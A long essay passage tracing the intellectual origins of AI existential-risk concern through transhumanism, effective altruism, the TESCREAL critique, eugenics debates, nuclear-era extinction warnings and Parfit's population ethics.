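In the third step, the emphasis moves from promise to danger. Early fundraising stressed the promise. In 2002 Yudkowsky's institute asked, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" and presented smarter-than-human AI as a direct solution to cancer, AIDS and world hunger. In 2006 Aubrey de Grey, who wanted to cure ageing, argued that more than 100,000 people die every day of things that almost never kill the young, so no other cause could save as many lives. Both appeals predate Giving What We Can, and both rest on the idea of getting the most good from each donation. Of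 the evidence Gleiberman collects, I find these appeals the hardest for the Oxford account to explain away, because they show transhumanists reasoning about charity much as effective altruists later did.

The language of danger came mostly from Bostrom. In "Astronomical Waste" he calculated that reaching the stars one second sooner would add more than 10²⁹ human lives. He still concluded that utilitarians should put caution before speed, because a catastrophe would lose the whole future and a delay would lose only part of it. If a settled universe would last a billion years, cutting the chance of losing it by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay.

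Gleiberman reads this turn as "inoculation", a critic's term for admitting a project's flaws early to protect it. She argues that people who warn about AI get to frame the debate, and that their warnings make AI's arrival sound inevitable. She cites Bostrom's remark in 2015 that it would be a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed. She also points to grants made in the name of safety, such as the $30 million that Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's largest funder, gave OpenAI in 2017. OpenAI's ChatGPT later set off an industry-wide race.

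But a sincere transhumanist who believes that 10²⁹ lives a second are at stake has all the reason he needs to put safety first, whether or not anyone is watching. The inoculation theory is also hard to test, since both praise for AI and warnings about AI count in the theory's favour. A demand to stop building AI ought to count against it. Yudkowsky had called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide shutdown only weeks before Gleiberman wrote, in April 2023, that effective altruists thought a halt wrong-headed.

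Her last claim, that the work on poverty was "merely a stepping stone", is about motives, and she cites her own work for it. Toby Ord did work with Bostrom early on. They wrote an article together in 2006 on status quo bias, which bears on human enhancement, and Ord had a post at Bostrom's institute before effective altruism existed. But Parfit held off signing the Giving What We Can pledge while he pressed its founders to look beyond present poverty. It is odd that they needed persuading if their work on poverty was a cover for concern about the far future.

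### A utilitarian among the founders

In a 1998 declaration, members of Bostrom and Pearce's World Transhumanist Association said it would be tragic if fear and needless bans kept people from the benefits of technology, and also tragic if a disaster or war involving advanced technology drove intelligent life extinct. So organised transhumanists had raised human extinction as a concern years before Bostrom's institute opened at Oxford. The association, now called Humanity+, also had a journal, first the *Journal of Transhumanism* and then the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, where Bostrom published his definition of existential risk.

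In 2002 the Belgrade astronomer Ćirković published a shorter version of another such argument there. *Forecast for the Next Eon* argued that cosmology could become a practical matter much sooner than people assume, if an intelligent community wants to make the most of its creative potential, and that this might raise urgent questions for policy. Longtermists later took the same step from the size of the cosmic future to what we should do now, though Ćirković wrote in his abstract of creative potential, where a utilitarian would write of happiness.

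*Transhumanism*, by the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022), may help explain why these people thought about AI when Parfit did not. Farman locates the movement's core argument in a view of the human mind, though the movement is better known for wanting to enhance bodies. Anyone who hopes to move a mind into a computer already believes that a computer can have a mind, and can easily go on to believe that a computer could have a better one.

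Pearce contributed an ethical theory to transhumanism with *The Hedonistic Imperative*, which he put online in 1995. It proposed using genetic engineering and drugs to abolish suffering in all sentient life, a project he called "paradise engineering". The transhumanists were therefore not just libertarian technologists, and they did not need outside philosophers to give them a moral theory.

However, Pearce is a negative utilitarian, which means he gives priority to reducing suffering over adding happiness. On the strictest version of that view, only suffering counts, so a painless end to all sentient life would be no loss. Pearce doesn't campaign for extinction, and he wants future beings to live in bliss, but his theory doesn't support Parfit's claim that the last 1% of deaths matter most. That claim needs the total view or something near it. Gleiberman's own footnotes trace the moral standing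 of future people to J. J. C. Smart in 1973 and to Parfit in 1984, and she remarks that Smart's discussion outlines many planks of contemporary transhumanism. The premise came into the subculture from moral philosophy, although it did so early.

### Seven ideologies in one bundle

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a larger claim in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. They set out to identify the ideologies driving the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do roughly any intellectual task. They began working together in late 2022, and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL because their drafts were filling up with words like "singularitarianism". According to Jaiswal's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on money and organisations, and histories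 of eugenics and transhumanism.

They give four grounds for treating the seven as one:

- The ideologies share historical roots in transhumanism, and their present communities overlap.
- They share an eschatology, a doctrine of last things, in which AGI brings either utopia or doom.
- Discriminatory attitudes are common among their members, including a preoccupation with IQ.
- They have great influence through rich supporters such as Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Dustin Moskovitz.

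The first ground is the only one that concerns ancestry, and the evidence for it is very good for some of the seven but weaker for others. Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the two best-known singularitarians, both took part in the Extropian movement. Yudkowsky's institute employed Ben Goertzel, who founded modern cosmism. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's, suggested the term AGI to him and later co-founded DeepMind. Thiel gave DeepMind early funding after a conference that Yudkowsky had helped to start. These are contacts between named people at the right time, so they pass the test that Wiener fails.

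Effective altruism is harder to fit into this account. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym*, an undated reply to doubters, Torres writes that "everything else is downstream from Extropianism" and traces effective altruism to Yudkowsky's rationalists. The movement did have roots online. A footnote gives a different and better route, through Ord's article with Bostrom and his position at the institute. But Ord's pledge to give away part of his income doesn't depend on his contact with transhumanists, because it follows from Singer's premises alone, which were in print sixteen years before *Extropy*.

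Torres considers longtermism nearly identical to cosmism, but grants that longtermists base their hopes for space on a more explicit ethical foundation, the total view. A critic who wants to place longtermism wholly inside the subculture has to account for this difference, because the total view turns a vision of the future into a duty to protect it.

*The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) gives a small measure of the overlap in a neighbouring field, research on the moral standing of machines. Keyword searches of that literature found 15 hits for "transhumanism" (5.6% of the total) and 7 for "effective altruism" (2.6%). Those figures are low for a topic so close to transhumanists' interests, but keyword searches miss people who belong to a movement without naming it. The study also notes that six of the seven references in an early essay on machine suffering were to people in those two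 communities.

### The replies to the bundle thesis

*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, by the writer Ozy Brennan, concedes more than most critics of the term do. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will shape the future more than almost any other technology, and that intelligences descended from us should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. An outsider to Silicon Valley may likewise need a word for what its factions share.

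Brennan objects that Torres attributes the assumptions behind a conversation to everyone in it. An effective altruist can accept the arguments about dangerous AI and have no wish to become posthuman. Brennan also suspects that Torres's real target is analytic moral philosophy, which is full of repellent thought experiments. If so, this counts against the subculture account, because the habits that alarm Torres would come from academic philosophy rather than transhumanism.

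James Hughes, another critic, has a stake in the dispute because his strategy paper is Gleiberman's best evidence. He and the researcher Eli Sennesh wrote an essay whose title links the attack on TESCREAL to conspiracy theories. They were still contesting the acronym in November 2025 on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025), where they argued for an alternative to "bourgeois" futurism. The charge of conspiracy is unfair to the documented part of the thesis, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky do fit most of the seven labels, and this can be shown without alleging a plot.

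Torres answers the critics with a narrower definition, under which a TESCREAList must believe that we ought to create one or more posthuman species, either by transforming ourselves or by building successors. Some effective altruists therefore don't qualify. Torres adds that this definition may differ from Gebru's. To address the quarrels between factions, Torres compares the seven ideologies to positions on a wall map, which are distinct up close but merge into one from across the room.

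The narrower definition makes the thesis easier to defend but less informative about origins. If members must want posthumans to exist, it is unsurprising that their ideas descend from transhumanism. This definition also excludes Singer, Parfit and donors to malaria charities. The map has a similar weakness. Viewed from far enough away, it would also merge utilitarians with Christians who tithe, so tracing which idea came from which requires a closer look.

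Writers have continued to use the thesis despite this. Jacobin (2025) used it to explain why technology magnates seem careless of human lives. *Whose Safety?* also relies on it, and adds that fear of an apocalypse drives members to build superintelligence first. Torres (2025), in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, applied it to a new book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares and accused them of hiding a transhumanist agenda behind concern for safety. That accusation is hard to reconcile with the fact that Yudkowsky has advertised his hopes for a singularity since 1996.

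### The descent from eugenics

Gebru and Torres's most serious charge is that the TESCREAL bundle descends from eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, traces the values behind much of the drive for AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. In their history, as Jaiswal reports it, a first wave of eugenics began with Francis Galton after Darwin. Its supporters tried to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Gebru and Torres place the bundle in a second wave, which arose in the 1990s when genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation.

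The link between the waves is the biologist Julian Huxley. According to Globaia, whose website sets out the paper's argument letter by letter, Huxley developed transhumanism while he was president of the British Eugenics Society, from 1959 to 1962, but the Huxley text on the same page dates from 1957. This error matters little to the argument, because Huxley had been active in the society for decades. The argument does have a gap between Huxley and the Extropians. Bostrom's history of the movement credits Huxley with the word "transhumanism", but Bostrom wrote it in 2005, and founders of movements often look for distinguished forerunners afterwards. The thesis needs evidence that someone around *Extropy* in 1988 took the idea from Huxley.

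Documents from the time give evidence of attitudes within the subculture, though not of its descent. In the mid-1990s Bostrom sent the Extropians' list an email that asserted Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He published it with an apology in January 2023. His 2002 paper on existential risk included a short passage on "dysgenic" pressures, the worry that less gifted people were having more children, though he did not think it an important danger. The email and the paper show that some of the old eugenicists' concerns were present in the subculture, but not how many members shared them.

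Torres calls transhumanism "eugenics on steroids", arguing that the old eugenicists wanted to perfect our species while transhumanists want to leave it behind. Transhumanists reply that they reject coercion and leave the choice to individuals. That is a strong reply if what was wrong with eugenics was forced sterilisation, but individual choice doesn't remove the problem if what was wrong was ranking human lives by intelligence.

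Neither Parfit nor Singer took his ethics from Galton, Huxley or the Extropians, and the claimed lineage reaches longtermism through transhumanism rather than through either of them. Some of their arguments nonetheless resemble eugenics. In Parfit's example, Clare ought to wait two months so that she has a child without a disease, and in 2001 the bioethicist Julian Savulescu used Parfit's reasoning to argue that parents should select the child likely to have the best life. Many disabled people see eugenics in that argument. They see it even more in Singer's argument that parents may sometimes end the life of a severely disabled newborn, partly because they might then have another child with better prospects. Singer's argument is about the welfare of the child and the family and gives no weight to the gene pool, but his disabled critics object to it because it still ranks lives.

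The dates fit the subculture account poorly. In 1984, the year Parfit published *Reasons and Persons*, his Oxford colleague Jonathan Glover published *What Sort of People Should There Be?*, a cautious defence of some genetic engineering. *Extropy* first appeared four years later, so Oxford philosophers had no need to borrow from the transhumanists, at least on the ethics of enhancement.

### Three pillars

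Carla Zoe Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, offer a narrower thesis, and they wrote it from inside the field. Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at its Cambridge counterpart. They argue that the approach on which the field was founded, which they call techno-utopian, rests on three beliefs:

1. A future of maximal technological development could hold enormous value, particularly in the lives of posthumans.
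2. Failing to realise that value would be an existential catastrophe.
3. We have an overwhelming moral obligation to avoid such a failure.

They think these rest on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, the view that in some choices the effects on the far future should decide what we do. They present the approach as an "ideal type", a simplified model that real authors match to different degrees. Unlike the bundle, it therefore doesn't raise the problem of who counts as a member. They need to show only that the standard definitions have these beliefs built into them, not that every researcher wants to be posthuman.

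Bostrom's 2013 typology supports this case well. It says humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that physics allows. Cremer and Kemp point out that, by this definition, a billion years of sustainable and equal life without major technical progress would be a catastrophe in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Hardly anyone outside the subculture would agree. By May 2021, Bostrom's two main papers on the concept had 1,046 citations between them, compared with 24 for one of the few papers with an alternative framework.

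Yet the case for preventing extinction does not depend equally on the three pillars. Cremer and Kemp quote a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth, and a high one of 10⁵⁸ happy simulated lives if our descendants settle the stars. Even the low estimate amounts to more than a million future people for each person alive today, and Parfit's argument about extinction works with that figure. The transhumanist pillar matters for the judgement that a contented, low-technology future would be a disaster. The subculture therefore influenced how Bostrom defined existential risk, but the reason for treating extinction as uniquely bad owes little to it.

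Cremer and Kemp also object that few people hold these beliefs. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. In a survey of philosophers, only 23.6% were consequentialists, a broad group that includes utilitarians. They say that being unrepresentative doesn't make the pillars wrong, but they think it makes them risky as the sole basis for decisions that affect everybody.

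### Whether the origin settles anything

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a paper on the quarrel between AI ethics and AI alignment researchers, reports that some on the ethics side think these origins undermine the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment work. That inference is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its source. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* gives the example of the political philosopher John Rawls, who wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that a society should try to prevent the spread of serious genetic defects, yet few people think this discredits his theory.

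Origins can still matter, to a limited extent, to what we should believe. Most of us can't assess the arguments about AI ourselves, so we rely on the fact that many clever people are worried. Their number would be strong evidence if they had reached their view separately, but if most of them got it from the same mailing list, a hundred of them are little better evidence than the first few. The list's early record is also poor. Torres notes that in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted the singularity for 2021, and that he expected nanotechnology to kill everyone by 2010.

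That is a good reason to discount the Extropians' confidence about dates, but not to discount the arguments. Wiener's bottle factory story is no less convincing because transhumanists later told similar ones, and Wiener wasn't looking forward to a singularity. The same applies to Torres, on the other side, who came to the subject through transhumanism and was a longtermist before turning against it. Torres told the writer R. U. Sirius of first meeting transhumanism in the mid-2000s and being very critical of it at the time. That history may explain why Torres writes so heatedly, but it has no bearing on whether Torres is right about Huxley.

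## The case that the lineage belongs to mainstream thought about human survival

The case for a mainstream lineage is that the Oxford philosophers came late to a discussion of human survival that geologists, astronomers, novelists and physicists had been having for two centuries, and mainly stated its moral point more exactly. In 1773 the French astronomer Jérôme Lalande calculated the odds of a comet hitting the Earth, and in 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others warned that hydrogen bombs might end the human race. On this view, people who trace concern about AI risk to Parfit or the Extropians trace it to too small a circle.

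The historian Thomas Moynihan makes the fullest version of this case. *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (Moynihan, 2020) treats today's research as continuing a project that began more than two centuries ago.

### Why nobody expected extinction

Moynihan argues that human extinction is a new idea. People have always told stories about the end of the world, but those stories almost never leave the universe empty. In a religious apocalypse, God ends the world for a reason, and the souls of the dead go on elsewhere. Extinction would have no purpose, and nobody would be left to witness it. The Italian poet Giacomo Leopardi joked in the early nineteenth century that the rivers would not be tired of flowing after we had gone.

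Before the Enlightenment, most educated Europeans assumed that the world could not permanently lose anything valuable. Aristotle thought that every art and science had probably flourished and perished infinitely many times. Lucretius wrote of humankind perishing, but he expected the loss to be made good eventually. After Copernicus, people took the same comfort from the idea that other planets have people, which would make the end of ours a local misfortune. According to Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the planets we can see is inhabited.

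In Moynihan's account, three sciences weakened this confidence, beginning with geology. Medieval scholars took fossils for jokes of nature, stones that happened to imitate animals. From the 1660s the English polymath Robert Hooke argued that earthquakes had remade the planet and that some species had become "quite lost", which Moynihan counts as the first unequivocal endorsement of the idea that species go extinct. The naturalist John Ray preferred to think the missing creatures still lived in some unexplored region. That was easier to believe of shellfish than of mammoths, and by 1800 the French zoologist Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species. Beard and Torres argue that scientists could still think of humans as separate from nature until Darwin published On the Origin of Species in 1859.

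Population science grew out of the pricing of annuities. In the late 1600s, mathematicians who wanted to know how long customers would live found regular patterns in the records of births and deaths, which let them treat a whole population as one quantity and project it forward. Moynihan, in *The Classification of Humankind, and the Birth of Population Science*, points out that one of the first writers to do so, Montesquieu, was also one of the first to mention extinction as a natural event. In 1721 Montesquieu calculated that the Earth would be an uninhabited desert within ten centuries. He was wrong about the trend, since the world's population was growing, but he had described humanity as a total that could fall to zero. David Hume replied to him in 1754 and agreed at least that our species would die out one day, like any other.

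Probability let people say how worried they should be. Lalande put the chance of a collision at 1 in 76,000 even for a comet whose orbit crosses the Earth's. In 1810 the German astronomer Wilhelm Olbers estimated one comet strike every 220 million years, or about a 1 in 2.2 million chance per century. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next hundred years at one in a million. His figure is strikingly close to Olbers's, though Olbers was estimating strikes rather than existential catastrophes.

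Olbers could work from the number of known comets, but nobody can do that for an event without precedent. Moynihan credits Thomas Bayes with the method for estimating such risks. Bayes's 1763 essay showed how to start from a degree of belief and revise it as evidence arrives. Moynihan imagines an urn with unknown numbers of white and black balls, where drawing a black one kills the whole species. We have only ever drawn white, but that doesn't prove there are no black ones. Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI is a Bayesian probability of this kind. Bayes himself was writing for other mathematicians about an abstruse puzzle and was not thinking about extinction.

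I think most of this history is right, but it traces what people became able to think and shows little about who influenced whom. By 1960 schoolchildren in Oxford and Los Angeles knew that the dinosaurs had died out. Parfit and the Extropians both inherited Cuvier's discovery of extinction, so it cannot help us choose between them.

Moynihan's timeline also makes it harder to separate the mainstream from the subculture. He credits the eminent British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal with producing, in about 1930, the first coherent synthesis of ideas about humanity's long-term potential, the risks to it, space settlement and transhumanism. If Haldane and Bernal count as mainstream, much of what the Extropians believed was mainstream sixty years before *Extropy*.

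Moynihan isn't neutral. He worked with the Future of Humanity Institute, and he told Hear This Idea that he was looking for cases of clear progress to set against historians who use the past to discredit our present values. In *Elites Against Extinction*, a hostile review of his book, Harper (2021) objects that Moynihan leaves out eugenics. The objection has some force. Respectable conservationists wrote two of the earliest book-length studies of how civilisation might collapse, William Vogt's *Road to Survival* and Fairfield Osborn's *Our Plundered Planet*, and Beard and Torres describe both as dripping with racial prejudice. Showing that the field has scientific origins would therefore not answer the charge that Gebru and Torres bring against it.

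### The bomb

Nuclear weapons turned extinction into a political issue. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a fission bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues soon dismissed the idea and went ahead, though Moynihan notes that scientists later thought the question had needed more research. In June 1945 a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago signed the Franck report, which argued against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan and predicted an arms race. Members of the same circle started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose first issue came out four months after Hiroshima. Its Doomsday Clock, which shows how close humanity is to destroying itself, first appeared in 1947 at seven minutes to midnight. After the Soviet test of 1949, the editor moved it to three minutes to midnight. It reached two minutes in 1953, after both the United States and the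 Soviet Union had exploded thermonuclear weapons.

In their 1955 manifesto, Russell and Einstein put the choice as "Shall we put an end to the human race; or shall mankind renounce war?" Two years later Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, began the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs met and did much of the groundwork for the test-ban and non-proliferation treaties. Russell also helped to set up the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and a smaller group for civil disobedience. In his last speech, in 1968, Martin Luther King told a church audience in Memphis that the choice was now "nonviolence or nonexistence". By then presidents, marchers and preachers were speaking about human survival, though hardly any of them had read any population ethics.

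Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, call the scientists and philosophers of those years the "true foundation" of the study of existential risk. But in the history Beard wrote with Torres a year later, the same people belong to the field's "prehistory", and the field proper begins with the transhumanists after 2000. Bronson ran the *Bulletin* when she and Beard wrote the chapter, which may explain some of the difference. The two histories also differ in substance, on whether a field begins when people start working on its problem or when they start thinking of it in its present terms.

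Most of the nuclear warnings were about people who were already alive, whereas for Parfit and Bostrom the greatest loss in extinction is the future. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto warned that a war with H-bombs would bring sudden death to a minority and to the rest "a slow torture of disease and disintegration". That prospect is appalling even to people who reject the total view, so a person-affecting philosopher such as Narveson could have signed the manifesto.

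But in the 1954 BBC broadcast from which the manifesto grew, Russell remarked on how short human history had been and said that the triumphs of the future should immeasurably exceed those of the past if we let ourselves survive. In 1973 the astronomer Ernst Öpik wrote of "thousands of future generations which never will behold the light of day". A year later, the economist Robert Heilbroner placed his hope in our ability to form a bond with future generations.

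Jonathan Schell, a staff writer on *The New Yorker*, made unborn generations a central theme of *The Fate of the Earth*, a book that began as three essays in February 1982. The first essay described a nuclear holocaust, and the second, "The Second Death", was about the people who would never be born because of it. He compared the end of a species as young as ours to "a case of infant mortality".

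Schell's science has lasted less well than his moral point. He thought that nuclear explosions could destroy the ozone layer and leave the planet uninhabitable, but Ord finds in *The Precipice* that the theory has not held up. Ord also disputes the common claim that we have enough weapons to kill everyone several times over. The claim comes from multiplying the 140,000 deaths at Hiroshima by 200,000, the number of Hiroshima bombs that would equal today's arsenals, which gives 28 billion. But most people live less densely than the people of Hiroshima did, and large bombs kill less efficiently than small ones. The New York Review of Books reports that Ord considers 250 million a reasonable estimate of the deaths from blast and fire in a full-scale war.

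In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues argued that smoke from burning cities could cause a nuclear winter, darkening the sky for years and destroying harvests across the world. Sagan set out the moral implications in *Foreign Affairs* that winter. Some people had argued that a war that killed everyone would be only about ten times worse than one that killed several hundred million. Sagan replied that we should also count the people who would never be born. Assuming a steady population, lives of about a hundred years and another ten million years for our species, he put their number at some 500 trillion. On that basis, he wrote, extinction was a million times worse than the smaller war.

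Sagan's argument is nearly the same as Parfit's comparison of the two wars, and it appeared in the main journal of the American foreign-policy establishment shortly before *Reasons and Persons* came out. Sagan made it without a theory of population ethics, and it would have been in print even if Parfit had never written his last chapter. I think this is the best single piece of evidence for the mainstream account, because it bears on whether things would have gone differently without the Oxford philosophers, which is the hardest thing to establish.

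### Parfit and the bomb

Parfit was thinking about nuclear war long before 1982. As an undergraduate in the early 1960s he wrote for the Oxford student magazine *Isis*. According to an editorial from that time, quoted by David Edmonds, the aim of all action should be to reduce suffering. Two kinds stood out, the hypothetical suffering of "the nuclear furnace", which would burn a third of the world, or a thousand million people, and the actual suffering of the remaining two thirds. Edmonds remarks that Parfit was still making the same case when he spoke to the Oxford Union in 2015.

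Parfit took his example, and probably his sense of urgency, from the nuclear age, but his argument about extinction doesn't seem to have come from it. The student editorial is about the suffering of people alive in the 1960s. It describes a nuclear war that leaves two thirds of the world alive, and does not discuss what would be lost if nobody survived. Someone who took "reduce suffering" as the aim of *all* action might even conclude that a painless end for everyone would not be bad, and Pearce's theory has the same problem. By 1984 Parfit thought that killing the last 1% would be far worse than killing the first 99%. In the years between, he had spent more than a decade on philosophy, including the question of whether it can be good to cause people to exist.

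Parfit may have taken the idea from Schell. The New York Review puts Schell and Sagan first and says that professional philosophers "soon" took up the idea, giving Parfit as the example. The review supports this order with dates, but it doesn't point to any place where Parfit cites Schell or mentions having read him. Moynihan's timeline lists Schell's book under 1982 and Parfit's under 1984 without connecting them.

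The dates also support Schell's influence on Parfit less than they seem to. According to Dancy, Parfit told All Souls in 1975, seven years before Schell's essays, that he was considering a book to be called "Future Generations". He was supervising work on population ethics by 1978. Dancy's memoir also records that Parfit spent the summer of 1961 in a temporary post at *The New Yorker*, offered to him by William Shawn, who was still the editor when the magazine ran Schell's essays. That job doesn't show that Parfit read the essays. He may well have read them, since they were among the most discussed magazine articles of the decade and he was finishing a book that ends with a nuclear war. At most they could have affected how he wrote the last few pages.

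Parfit's reliance on scientists in general is clearer. He took it as given that we can now destroy mankind, and since he was not a physicist, he had to rely on physicists for that claim. If Ord is right that nuclear winter would probably leave survivors, Parfit's third outcome, a nuclear war that kills everyone, was less likely than he supposed.

Other philosophers were organising against nuclear weapons at the same time. In 1983 John Somerville founded International Philosophers for the Prevention of Nuclear Omnicide, which wanted to apply philosophy to the threat and work for a just social and economic basis for peace. There is no sign that Parfit had anything to do with it. Like Öpik and Heilbroner, it is a parallel that shows only that many others shared his fears.

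### All Souls and the British Academy

Supporters of the mainstream account can also point to Parfit's academic standing, which is the easiest part of their case to document. He held posts from 1967 until he retired at All Souls, which has no undergraduates and elects its fellows by a notoriously hard examination. Oxford University Press published his books. The British Academy elected him in 1986, and in 2014 he won the Rolf Schock Prize, one of the highest honours in philosophy. In the 1980s he ran a seminar in the college's Old Library with Amartya Sen, Ronald Dworkin and G. A. Cohen, which students called "Star Wars". Prospect's *Reason and romance* (2014) describes a room packed with awestruck postgraduates.

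He was also unusually open to correction. Before *Reasons and Persons* was published, he sent the draft, including the last chapter, to more than a hundred philosophers around the world, and 56 of them replied with comments. The Extropians' mailing list had no comparable review.

Philosophers' respect for Parfit does not imply that they endorsed everything he wrote, or everyone who later cited him. All Souls admired him mainly for his work on personal identity, and it nearly let him go. When he applied for a senior post in 1980, he had not produced any of the three books he had promised, and the college extended his fellowship only until 1984, with a warning. Population ethics had little standing even after *Reasons and Persons* appeared, if Beard is right that philosophers saw it as a dead end for new PhDs. Parfit was mainstream in that the leading people in his field knew and respected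 him, but his concern for future generations was a minority interest among them.

Parfit was an established philosopher who had already published his ideas about extinction through conventional academic channels. Oxford philosophers were therefore not just lending respectability to ideas that began on a mailing list.

### Rees, Cambridge and the missing link

The clearest line from the bomb scientists to today's researchers runs through Cambridge. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, took part in the Pugwash movement and knew Rotblat. In *Our Final Century* (2003), he gave our civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. Beard and Bronson quote his observation that the worst disasters used to come from nature, whereas the greatest catastrophes of the twentieth century were "directly induced by human agency". In 2012 he helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk,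 where Beard works.

Rees's book came too late to be the source of Bostrom's definition of existential risk, published in 2002, and his centre came too late to be the source of Bostrom's institute, which opened in 2005. Rees's career shows that a leading scientist could arrive at much the same worry through nuclear weapons and astronomy, but not that Bostrom arrived at it that way.

Oxford philosophers have since claimed the nuclear scientists as forebears. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord dates the present age of high risk, which he calls the "Precipice", from the first atomic test in July 1945, and he engages with Schell's evidence in detail. But as with the transhumanists who look back to Julian Huxley, claiming forebears in retrospect does not show that they were an influence. Ord had studied under Parfit and been a colleague of Bostrom long before he wrote the book.

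AI is harder for the mainstream account to explain. Nearly all the documented links concern nuclear weapons, and the scientists who did warn about machines, Wiener and Good, stood somewhat apart from the campaigns against those weapons. Neither the *Bulletin*'s founders nor the marchers of the 1960s worried that a computer would take over the world. Ord now puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in a thousand from nuclear war and one in ten from unaligned AI. Russell, Schell and Sagan gave their readers good reason to fear extinction, but not from the cause Ord considers most likely.

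## The case that several traditions merged at Oxford

The fourth view is that concern about AI grew out of separate traditions and took its present form when people from more than one of them began working together at Oxford in the 2000s. Each of the other accounts leaves out something that another includes, either an interest in machines or a reason for thinking extinction uniquely bad.

This view makes nearly everybody partly right, which is a reason for care. Almost any widely held idea will look like a merger if you look at the place where its supporters met. The claim is definite only if it means that people with different backgrounds worked together before the worry about AI had spread, and that their joint work differed from what they would have done separately. The Future of Humanity Institute is the place to check, since its early staff included Extropians and a former student of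 Parfit's, and an insurance company provided some of its funding.

### Three waves

Beard and Torres give the most careful account. They borrow the historian Thomas Kuhn's idea of a paradigm, a set of concepts and practices that researchers share, and divide the study of existential risk up to 2020 into three waves. Each wave has its own definitions, values, methods and ways of classifying risks.

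The transhumanist wave began with Bostrom's 2002 paper. Its members valued the future because of total utilitarianism and the hope of becoming posthuman, so they judged a disaster by how much potential it destroyed. They usually studied one cause at a time, such as an asteroid or a superintelligent machine, and looked for a step between trigger and disaster where someone could intervene. They also liked the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie defended at length. It starts from the assumption that you are a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Between 60 and 100 billion people have been born so far. If the final total is 200 billion, you are somewhere near the middle, which is unsurprising. If it is 100 trillion, you are among the first thousandth of all humans, which is unlikely. Supporters of the argument conclude that the smaller total is more likely than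 we thought, and that the end is probably nearer. People in the field widely accept this sort of reasoning, but outsiders generally don't.

The effective altruists came after 2009 and had no prior commitment to transhumanism. They compared causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and were willing to estimate probabilities even for very uncertain events. In 2015 Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at the institute, proposed redefining an existential catastrophe as any event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. Under this definition, a world tyranny could count even if it later collapsed by luck, because its rise would have greatly reduced the odds of a good future. Effective altruists also brought most of the field's money. By about 2020 a large share of its researchers, perhaps a clear majority, were effective altruists with longtermist views.

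The systems wave is the newest and least cohesive. Many of its members came from earth science, disaster studies and public policy, and some actively oppose the idea that we should maximise future value. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, complains that researchers in the field prefer "sexy" risks, such as AI and asteroids, which strike suddenly, belong to an obvious discipline and appeal to our pride in human ingenuity. She thinks topsoil loss and overfishing, which have none of these features, deserve far more attention. Three scholars of disaster law at Copenhagen distinguish a hazard, such as a huge volcanic eruption, from a vulnerability, such as harvests that fail, and from the exposure that connects them, such as dust blocking the sun everywhere at once. On this account, even a modest hazard can destroy a society that is vulnerable enough. Much of this work came from Cambridge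 and Copenhagen, so it fits poorly with any thesis about Oxford.

Beard and Torres warn that the waves were not cohesive groups and did not replace one another. Many scholars moved between them without feeling that they had changed their minds. In their account, for example, Bostrom begins the transhumanist wave, but they also discuss his 2019 paper on civilisation's vulnerabilities under the systems wave, along with work by Sandberg and Torres.

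The waves are therefore weaker evidence of a merger than they seem, because a merger requires separate traditions. Beard and Torres also find utilitarianism and transhumanism together in Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2003. By their account, he had already combined the two before there was an institute where people could meet. His combination could still have merged at Oxford with the ethics of giving that Ord took from Singer and Parfit.

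Torres later came to treat even this as one tradition, in which effective altruism descends from Extropianism. The chapter Torres wrote with Beard, which was published in 2024 but covers events only up to 2020, attributes Ord's decision to start giving money away to his reading of Singer and Parfit. Torres's later view does not change what Ord had read, so the chapter is the better guide on this point.

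### James Martin's gift

By 2003, Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, cautiously traces the institute to a piece of luck. James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology and written more than a hundred books, was planning to fund research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom heard about the plan from the bioethicist Julian Savulescu and made his case to the university's fundraisers. According to legend, someone then seated Bostrom next to Martin at a donors' dinner, and Martin was captivated. The story is hard to confirm, because Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner was which and Martin died in 2013.

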